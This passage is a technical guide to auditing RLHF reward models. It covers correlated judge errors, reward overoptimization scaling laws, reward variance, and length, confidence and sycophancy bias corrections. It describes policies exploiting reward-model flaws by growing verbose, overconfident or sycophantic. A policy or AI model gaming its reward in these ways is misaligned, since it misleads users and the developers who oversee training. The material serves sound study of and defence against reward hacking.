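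Luo and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. On 200 contested pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed with the majority of three human researchers on 11 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15, but the two models disagreed with each other on only 10. Since each judgment was a choice between two responses, the models made eight of the same errors, and Gemini would have caught only three of Claude's 11.

Other papers also find that judges share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges is worth about two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge, so changing the type of judge may not solve the problem.

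Weaker judges make more errors than leading models, but their errors are more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones. The smaller models were right on about 66% of pairs. By the same calculation, such a judge would repeat about 45% of a leading model's mistakes and wrongly contradict it on about 30% of all pairs, and someone would have to sort through these false alarms. A second leading model is therefore a more practical filter, provided that nobody treats agreement between the two leading models as proof that they are right.

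Several votes on the same pair should also count as one observation in a significance test. In one set of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, treating ten judges' votes as independent gave a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

Human spot checks are the main safeguard against errors that all the judges share. People should check a random sample of the failures that the judge confirmed, to find false alarms, and a random sample of the pairs on which it agreed with the reward model, to find missed failures. They should not see the scores or the judge's choice. If the judge agreed with the reward model on 400 pairs, and a person finds that both were wrong on 5 of 100 sampled pairs, the search has missed about 20 failures. If a person checks 60 confirmed failures and finds no false alarms, the false alarm rate is probably below 5%, because the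 upper end of the 95% interval is about $3/n$ when $n$ checks find none.

Where possible, the audit should also include questions with checkable answers. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases in language model judges, validates its findings on such questions because length bias or another bias could also distort validation based on subjective labels.

### When to stop searching

No search can show that a reward model has no failures left, but a developer can measure how well a search works by planting a known bias, as Wang and colleagues did. If the search misses the planted bias, finding nothing else is only weak evidence that the model has no other failures.

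It is reasonable to stop using a search method after two rounds on fresh prompts produce no new failure that a person confirms. The $3/n$ rule applies here too, so if 300 fresh prompts yield no failure, the method would probably find one on fewer than 1% of similar prompts. That limit covers only failures that the method can find and the judge can recognize, so the remaining budget is better spent on a different kind of search. For example, Bukharin and colleagues' attacker depends on a second reward model and can miss responses that both models overrate. A search for biased attributes might still find what those responses have in common.

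Failures that resemble the policy's own responses deserve attention first. Language models already invent details, for example, but a policy may never learn to use triple spaces, which never appeared in the sampled answers. How often a failure appears before training is only a rough guide, since some appear only once a policy is trained against the reward model.

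## Testing the reward model under optimization

The responses in a held-out test set come from people or language models that were not optimizing for the reward model's score. An optimizer keeps whichever responses the reward model scores highest, and these tend to be the ones it overrates. A reward model can therefore pass every test on fixed data and still train a poor policy. The remaining part of an audit is to optimize against the reward model on a small scale and measure the quality of the result.

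### Why selection finds the errors

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, which can be a respectable figure. But a response that scores 3 points above average is, on average, only 1.5 points better than average, because half of its advantage is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With quality $q$, error $e$ and score $r=q+e$, all measured from their averages:

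$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]=r\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If this were the only problem, optimization would always improve quality, just by less than the score suggests. Quality can fall only if the reward model's errors on the selected responses differ from its errors on ordinary ones. Suppose the training responses run from 50 to 300 words and the longer ones are usually better. A reward model can learn that longer is better and rank all of these responses well. Optimization then pushes the policy towards 900 words, where the rule no longer holds and the reward model has no data to correct it. Gao and colleagues think this kind of failure explains most of the decline in their experiments. They also mention optimized policies writing very long answers when short ones would have been better.

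### The 2022 experiment

Human ratings were too expensive for measuring the decline in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated this "gold" model's scores as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one, using best-of-N sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. The gold model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

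To compare different amounts of optimization, they used the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N, it follows from $N$ alone. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. For one random response, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, and the average of $\ln u$ is $-1/N$. The divergence is therefore

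$$\mathrm{KL}_N=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N=16$ this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The formula assumes that no two responses tie, so it overstates the distance for policies with little variety. For a policy that always gave the same answer, the true distance would be zero for any $N$.

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, two simple curves fitted the gold reward:

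$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly overoptimization reduces them. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement-learning curve at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. In an invented best-of-N example with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or an $N$ of about 1,400. The gain there is 1.25, compared with 0.99 for best-of-16. Best-of-N at ordinary values of $N$ may therefore never reach the point where the gain starts to decline, even with a reward model that would fail in a long training run.

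The team chose the best-of-N curve using data up to $N$ = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 pairs the reward models did barely better than chance. Using four times as many pairs raised the gold reward substantially, but training on the same pairs four times did not raise it.

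Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It only made the policy stop moving earlier, much as stopping the run would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

They also estimated the benefit of retraining the reward model along the way. If a run covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and the constants stay the same, the final gold reward is

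$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)+\beta d\ln k$$

The last term is the gain from retraining, which reduces the losses that $\beta$ describes but does not change the early slope $\alpha$. They derived this from the fitted curve and did not test it.

The experiment has two main limits. Its gold reward came from a model of the same type as the ones under test, with perfectly consistent labels. The experiment also measured only the gap between a reward model and its labels, not any gap between those labels and what people want. The basic pattern also appears without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits direct preference training.

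### The same reward models under best-of-16 and PPO

More recently, Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on a fixed dataset, RewardBench 2, can predict which reward models will perform well under optimization. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt in seven evaluations of math, code, general knowledge and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the responses it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. Scores in the Factuality domain predicted the results best, and scores in the Math domain were especially informative about math and code.

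They chose a fairly weak language model to write the responses because stronger ones got most of the 16 responses right, which left the reward models little to choose between. The correlation is therefore evidence about prompts that the policy gets right only some of the time.

They also trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. Every policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy and its training prompts.

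| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

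Among the nine matched reward models, a difference of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 made practically no difference to the policy. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the highest-scoring one produced a policy that scored 59.8. The benchmark was able to identify broken reward models but not to rank the decent ones.

The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking among 16 responses, but under PPO they did worse than all nine matched models. One of them improved the policy by only 0.4 points. The mismatch was fairly small, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT descend from the same base model and use the same tokenizer. All three reward models had trained on the Tulu preference data, one of them exclusively, so matching the training data did not make up for the mismatch in base model. The gap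 remained with a weaker KL penalty.

Without the three reversed-label controls, the benchmark's correlation with the published results is about 0.65 for best-of-16 and about −0.7 for PPO. The PPO correlation is negative because all five mismatched models happen to score well on the benchmark, not because accuracy is harmful. But a developer who downloaded the top model from a leaderboard would also be choosing a high-scoring model without matching it to their own starting model. Malik and colleagues advise applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own starting model instead of using the finished reward model.

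The PPO figures may not show overoptimization because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. A policy that improved and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed good. The nine matched reward models may differ more in how long PPO can safely train against them than in the best result it reaches.

A smaller experiment also gives little reason to rely on a benchmark alone. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models follow the wishes of individual users, then used six of the models for best-of-16 and for PPO with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. The rank correlation between their benchmark and the results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, although they describe the correlation as strong. Two random orderings of six models would have a rank correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The two older benchmarks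 in the comparison had rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A policy learns from the differences between the scores of its own responses. If all the responses that it is likely to write get nearly the same score, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to go on, even when the tiny differences are in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, express this through the reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to a prompt:

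$$V=\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. This bound holds for the gold reward as well as for the reward model's own score. In the proof, low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so the policy can't soon leave the flat region.

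Suppose one reward model gives four equally likely responses the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.0, and another gives them 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.47. Both models rank the responses identically. The variances are 0.1125 and 0.0005, a ratio of 225, so the lower bound on training time is about six times higher for the second model. The second model may still give widely different scores to responses that this policy almost never writes. Reward variance therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and Razin and colleagues proved that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

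To test this, they used ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs. Some pairs were on-policy (the starting policy wrote both responses), and the others came from the public UltraFeedback dataset. A sixth reward model kept the gold ranking but compressed the scores. The table shows the gold reward and four of the six reward models, rescaled to a common range.

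| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs on-policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Half on-policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| None on-policy | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The model with squeezed scores never ranked a pair incorrectly, but training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures are rough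 because there were only six reward models, and the negative correlation is largely due to the deliberately squeezed model.

High reward variance makes a policy change quickly, but the reward model must also be accurate on the policy's own responses for the change to be useful. Another experiment used each of four public reward models to train several policies. The least accurate, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but this did not carry over to the gold reward. In longer runs with imperfect reward models, the gold reward also levelled off earlier and sometimes fell.

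Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it does not depend on their variance, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may partly explain why the Llama-based reward models did well at best-of-16 and badly under PPO. However, Malik and colleagues do not report the reward variance of their models, so this explanation is untested.

### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

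A reward model can also pick the right response because of a feature that just happens to correlate with quality in the test data. An auditor can check for this directly in a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The reward model correctly picks the more sympathetic reply, but the reason it generates is that the reply uses a bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgments may learn to write lists.

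In one comparison, two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, differed in accuracy by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Each then provided the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy in a separate run. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent evaluations, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse.

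The two reward models differed much more in their reasoning than in their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and checked whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive points. On HelpSteer3, a dataset with human critiques, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had explanations that failed this check, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues gave each reward model a stricter score, which counts a correct verdict only if its explanation also passes. RRM-32B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 74.7%, but its strict score was 74.7% × (1 − 0.59), or 30.6%.

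Across the three benchmarks, ordinary accuracy correlated with the average performance of the trained policies at 0.22 to 0.38, while the strict score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These correlations appear to be based on only seven reward models, and one of them, RRM-32B, accounts for much of the difference. The published results for the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the strict score. The strict score still predicts performance better on each benchmark, but by a much smaller margin.

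The check also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest failure rate of the models tested, as one would expect if the check partly measures similarity to Gemini. But Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with those of human annotators and considered Gemini's judgments reliable.

Their training results are firmer evidence that the explanations matter. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model only to reach correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with faulty explanations rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their own method, R-Align, rewards a verdict only if the explanation also passes, and it brought that share down to 29.2%. Policies trained with this reward model averaged 61.7 on eight evaluations, compared with 59.4 for verdict-only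 training. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6.

A scalar reward model gives no explanation to check, so the nearest substitute is to make controlled edits and see which features change the score.

### Running an optimization test

A developer needs a measure of quality that does not come from the reward model or its training data. Tasks with checkable answers are the safest choice. For open-ended requests, people can compare the new policy's responses with the starting policy's, without knowing which is which. A language model can make most of these comparisons if people check a sample. The prompts should not appear in the reward model's training data.

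The first stage is a best-of-N sweep with the model that will be the starting policy. It needs no training. The developer samples, say, 256 responses to each of several hundred prompts and scores them all. Values of 4, 16, 64 and 256 for $N$ correspond to distances of 0.64, 1.84, 3.17 and 4.55 nats. There is no need to draw new samples for each $N$. If $M$ responses to a prompt are sorted from the lowest to the highest reward, and $g_i$ is the independent score of the $i$-th, the expected quality of the best of $N$ is

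$$\hat g_N=\sum_{i=N}^{M}\frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{M}{N}}\,g_i$$

The fraction is the probability that response $i$ has the highest reward in a random subset of $N$. This estimate requires an independent score for every response, which is practical when a program checks the answers. With human judges, rating only the winners at each $N$ takes less work.

If quality falls as $N$ grows, the reward model is already failing close to the starting policy, and a training run would waste money. If quality stays flat, the prompts may be too easy or too hard, so the developer should check that each prompt gets both good and bad responses. The developer can also use the same samples to measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses and its reward variance. No single variance threshold works for every model, but the developer can put several reward models on a common scale and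 compare their variances.

A good sweep is not enough to approve a reward model for reinforcement learning, as the Llama-based models showed. The second stage is a short training run with the intended starting policy, prompts and algorithm. This run should move the policy somewhat further from its starting point than the real run will, because a reward model that produces quick improvement at first can fail later. If the budget allows, a second run with a weaker KL penalty will reach the failures sooner. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and measures each one independently, reporting results separately for each type of task.

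The known biases need their own measurements, starting with the untrained policy as a baseline:

- For length, the developer records the average number of tokens and checks whether the reward still rises among responses of similar length.
- For confidence, the developer counts how often the policy expresses doubt, separately for its correct and incorrect answers.
- For agreement, the developer uses prompts in which the user states a wrong answer, and counts how often the policy endorses it.

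Measuring confidence and agreement in the policy's own responses extends the edit tests to the policy, because only those responses can show whether it has learned the reward model's biases.

### When to stop a run

The clearest reason to stop optimizing is that the reward keeps rising while the independent score falls. A single drop may be noise, so it is sensible to wait for a second one or compare the checkpoints prompt by prompt. The developer then returns to the best checkpoint and tests it on new prompts.

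A policy's average score can rise while its performance on one type of task gets worse. In one run by Lai and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained only on verdicts, the policy's average rose from 53.9 to 57.6. Its score on WildBench, a collection of difficult user requests, rose from 72.8 to 84.3, but its score on competition math problems from 2025 fell from 67.6 to 58.3. A developer who needs the policy to do well at math should stop such a run or change the reward, even if the average is rising.

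Changes in style can justify stopping optimization before the independent score falls. The warning signs are responses that keep getting longer without getting better, incorrect answers that no longer express doubt, and more frequent agreement with users who are wrong. The last two are failures in themselves, even if the main evaluation doesn't detect them.

A run can also fail because the reward barely moves. If the reward variance is also low, more training steps will help only slowly, and it is better to train the reward model on preference pairs written by the policy itself. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, reward models trained on more of these pairs had higher variance and ranked the policy's responses more accurately. If the reward rises but the independent score does not change, the policy is learning something that increases the reward but that the independent evaluation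 does not measure, and someone should read its responses before the run continues.

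## Correcting a bias and checking that the correction holds

A developer who has found a bias can retrain the reward model on different data, or keep the model and correct its scores. Either way, it is usually easy to show that the targeted bias has shrunk, but harder to show that a policy trained on the corrected scores gets better, because the policy may exploit another bias instead.

### Changing the training data

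Retraining is meant to weaken the link between a feature and the label. One method is to discard pairs until the data is balanced by length, but that leaves fewer pairs to learn from and did not always remove the bias in experiments by Singhal and colleagues.

Other methods add preference pairs to the training data. Lamparth and colleagues describe one called RRM, which pairs a prompt with responses written for other prompts and labels those responses as rejected. Some long responses are then rejected for being off topic, so length predicts the label less well. The method's guarantee depends on an assumed causal diagram and on the rule that a response written for another prompt is always worse. Liu and colleagues retrained five reward models with a version of RRM, and average accuracy on the hard RM-Bench comparisons rose from 52.5% to 56.8%. A developer can also add failures found by a search.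 But each new bias then requires new data and another training run, so correcting the finished model's scores is an attractive alternative.

### Subtracting the effect of length

The simplest correction is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for each character or token:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\alpha\,|y|$$

Huang and colleagues tested a penalty of $\alpha=0.001$ per character, which lowers the reward by one point for every 1,000 extra characters. The same penalty is almost four times as strong for the Ai2 model as for Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B, because the Ai2 model's average gap between chosen and rejected responses is that much smaller.

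Huang and colleagues proposed calibration, which estimates the effect of length from the scores themselves. For each length, they fit a line to the scores of responses with similar lengths, giving the closest lengths the most weight and outliers less. The fitted value $\hat r(|y|)$ is the typical score for that length. They then subtract the difference in typical scores from the difference in actual scores:

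$$\Delta'=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\big[\hat r(|y_1|)-\hat r(|y_2|)\big]$$

Suppose a 300-word response scores 2.0 and a 150-word response to the same prompt scores 1.7. If typical scores for these lengths are 1.5 and 0.9, the method attributes 0.6 points to length. Subtracting this from the original difference of 0.3 gives −0.3, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

Calibration needs no preference labels and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on one processor. Huang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.11 points on the first RewardBench across 33 reward models, with larger gains for the more biased ones.

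The method assumes that longer responses are, on average, no better than shorter ones. Where they are better, calibration removes reward they deserve. When Shinoda and colleagues tested the reward model FsfairX on RM-Bench, calibration raised accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% on hard pairs, where the better response has the plainer style. On easy pairs, where the better response is the more elaborate one, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so calibration had mostly replaced one bias with its opposite. The fixed penalty changed accuracy less, to 59.6% on hard pairs and 82.4% on easy pairs, and raised overall accuracy to 73.0%.

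### Projecting a bias direction out of the internal state

Anyone can count characters, but a bias against hedging offers no such number to subtract. Fein and colleagues look for the bias in the reward model's final internal state, a list of numbers $h$. They collect responses with and without a feature and take the direction from one average state to the other:

$$p=\frac{\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}}{\lVert\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-}\rVert}$$

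For length, $\bar h_{+}$ comes from verbose correct solutions to GSM8K problems and $\bar h_{-}$ from concise ones. For hedging, the two sets contain the same answers with and without an expression of doubt. Projection then subtracts the part of the state that lies along $p$:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

Setting the strength $\alpha$ to 1 removes everything along the bias direction. To remove several biases, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to each other, then subtracts each one.

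If the linear layer has weights $w$ and $\alpha$ is 1, the new score is

$$r'=r-(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$$

The correction subtracts $(w^\top p)(p^\top h)$ from the score, where $w^\top p$ is how much the score depends on the direction $p$ and $p^\top h$ is how far the response's state $h$ lies along it. Suppose $w^\top p$ is 0.5, and $p^\top h$ is 3 for a long response and 1 for a short one. If their scores are 3.5 and 2.9, the long response loses 1.5 points and the short one loses 0.5. The new scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the short response now ranks higher.

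Projection reduced three of the biases that Fein and colleagues measured:

- For length, it narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose solutions, whichever of the two a model had favored.
- For hedging, it reduced the penalty in all five reward models. Afterwards, each model tended to prefer direct answers on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions it had ranked incorrectly.
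- For position, it significantly reduced the bias in three of the five models.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after either the length or the position correction, and did not change after the hedging correction. Fein and colleagues concluded that the corrections did no significant harm, but their test was lenient, allowing a loss of up to five points.

When applied to sycophancy, projection could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other losses. The direction that encodes agreement apparently also carries information the reward model needs. Fein and colleagues also class the preference for particular language models' styles as resistant to projection. They argue that this preference is entangled with content and can have several causes that vary with the prompt, so one direction is unlikely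 to capture it.

The strength of the projection matters even for biases that it can reduce. Fein and colleagues applied projection to the preference for high-confidence labels and measured the correlation between a reward model's preferred label and its accuracy. At full strength, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. At half strength, the Llama model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

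The correction also depends on the data used to find the direction. Correcting Skywork-V2-Llama-8B with the direction from math solutions raised its pooled length correlation on RewardBench 2 from 0.267 to 0.305. An increase is reasonable for math, where the model scores long solutions too low, but not for open-ended requests, where it already seems to favor long responses. Fein and colleagues therefore computed a new direction for open-ended prompts. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 responses, the average size of the within-prompt length correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models.

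### Other 2026 methods that need no retraining

Shinoda and colleagues find the neurons in a reward model whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When the model scores a response, they hold these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. On RM-Bench, this avoided calibration's losses largely because it had little effect on FsfairX, whose accuracy went from 88.4% to 89.0% on easy pairs and from 49.8% to 49.0% on hard ones.

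The corrected reward model did somewhat better as a source of training data. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to label preference pairs, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. The neuron correction raised the resulting policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 49.7% to 51.2%, and from 37.8% to 39.5% after adjusting for length. With calibration, the length-adjusted rate rose to 43.1%, but the unadjusted rate fell to 47.1%.

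BIASREDUCER, from Liu and colleagues, edits the weights of the linear layer. It learns a direction $C$ for each of several named attributes, including length, confidence and sycophancy, and reduces the layer's dependence on it:

$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C$$

The published formula has the same form as projection, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the method chooses the strength $\lambda$ separately for each attribute, subject to a limit on lost accuracy. For a new dataset, the method selects the edits for attributes that strongly affect the scores, without needing to know which responses people preferred.

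Average accuracy across five reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard RM-Bench comparisons, and from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. The second gain is difficult to interpret because the preferred response in that test is always the shorter one.

Liu and colleagues also trained two policies with GRPO, which is better evidence. Qwen3-4B's responses grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. A separate language model rated their quality at 4.29 out of 10 with the original and 4.53 with the edited one. Llama-3.2-3B's responses were shorter and less sycophantic with the edited reward model, and their quality was practically the same. However, measures of quality, verbosity and sycophancy can miss a change in how confidently a policy states its answers.

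### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues found such a change after adding a length penalty. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated the training four times at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
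| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than an incorrect one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (factual questions, free-form answers) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | No change | No change |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate, and its stated confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

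Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias redirects optimization onto another. When a length penalty makes answers more confident, this is probably because expressions of doubt add length, so the penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

The experiment covers one policy and one reward model, and it does not show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. The accuracy loss is much more striking than the rise of 0.04 in stated confidence, and shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to recall facts or work through a question. Whatever the mechanism, the correction did harm that measuring length could not detect.

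### Why audit data alone cannot settle the question

A correction can move a feature it does not target, as in a simple case that Lamparth and colleagues solve exactly. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of three features of a response: length, confidence and quality. In the starting policy's responses, each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With a KL penalty of $\beta=1$, each feature's mean under the optimal policy is the sum of its correlations with all three features, including itself.

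Removing length from the score removes one term from each sum, so average confidence falls by the correlation between length and confidence, and average quality falls by the correlation between length and quality. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, meaning longer responses tend to be less confident, average confidence rises by 0.5 even though the score's weight on confidence has not changed.

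The table applies the same correction to four starting policies with invented correlations:

| Outcome | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Success with a side effect | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Substitution | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

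All four rows have the same reward model and the same correction, and differ only in the policy. If a developer tests the reward model and correction on a fixed set of responses, the results will therefore be the same in every row. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no score computed only from the audit distribution can always tell the four outcomes apart. This holds for ranking accuracy, correlations and any combination of such scores, even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit response.

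The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the RLHF objective and that the audit data stay the same when the starting policy changes, as they do for a public benchmark. Responses sampled from the starting policies would differ between the four rows, so the proof does not rule out an audit based on them. The theorem also proves only that such cases exist. An audit score can still be useful, for example for detecting that a reward model has become much less accurate, but it can't prove that a correction succeeded.

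A companion theorem shows that a developer can identify which of the four outcomes occurred from the audit data and the responses of two optimized policies, one trained on the original scores and one on the corrected scores. The developer compares the two policies' average true quality and their averages for every spurious feature that the correction did not target. The theorem follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the four outcomes, but it specifies what to measure. It also applies to direct preference training.

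### Published corrections under the same test

Calibration against length can pass an audit without removing the bias. It nearly removed the pooled correlation between length and reward in five reward models (0.316 to 0.037), but Lamparth and colleagues found that biases remained within prompts. On the open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval, all four newer models ended with negative correlations, three of them larger in magnitude than before. On GSM8K, all five models ended with positive correlations, which had grown in the four newer models. Subtracting the pooled trend overcorrects when that trend is steeper than the trend within prompts.

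Lamparth and colleagues also used the calibrated scores for best-of-N selection. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. Two of these three declines were larger than the measurement noise. Calibration can still help with reward models that strongly favor long answers. In the DPO experiments by Shinoda and colleagues, it raised the length-adjusted win rate in all four combinations of reward model and policy, although the ordinary win rate fell in three.

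Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, either in the original results or in the survey team's re-test. One of the five is the projection method, which Lamparth helped develop and which still improved quality for four of five reward models. Another 12 reported better optimized policies but did not track other biases that might have replaced the corrected one. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of an optimized policy. None of the 30 measured stated confidence in optimized policies. The published evidence therefore can't rule out substitution, though these gaps don't mean that the corrections failed.

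### A checklist for corrections

The recommendations by Lamparth and colleagues translate into four checks:

1. Start from at least two reference policies from different model families. For each one, optimize against the original and the corrected reward model with the same settings, using best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run.
2. Measure the true quality of the resulting responses independently of the reward model.
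3. Measure the features that the correction did not target. The minimum set is length, stated confidence and sycophancy.
4. Record the scale of the reward before and after the correction.

Sycophancy belongs on the list of things to check even when the correction targets length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A correction that favors short replies could therefore also favor endorsement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

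A correction usually changes the scale of the scores, which has the same effect as changing the KL penalty. The developer can multiply the corrected scores by a constant that restores their original scale and repeat the test. If confidence still rises, the change in scale does not explain the rise.

When a correction estimates how much the score depends on a feature, the developer should first subtract each prompt's average score and average feature value. This prevents differences between prompts from distorting the correction, as they can in pooled calibration.

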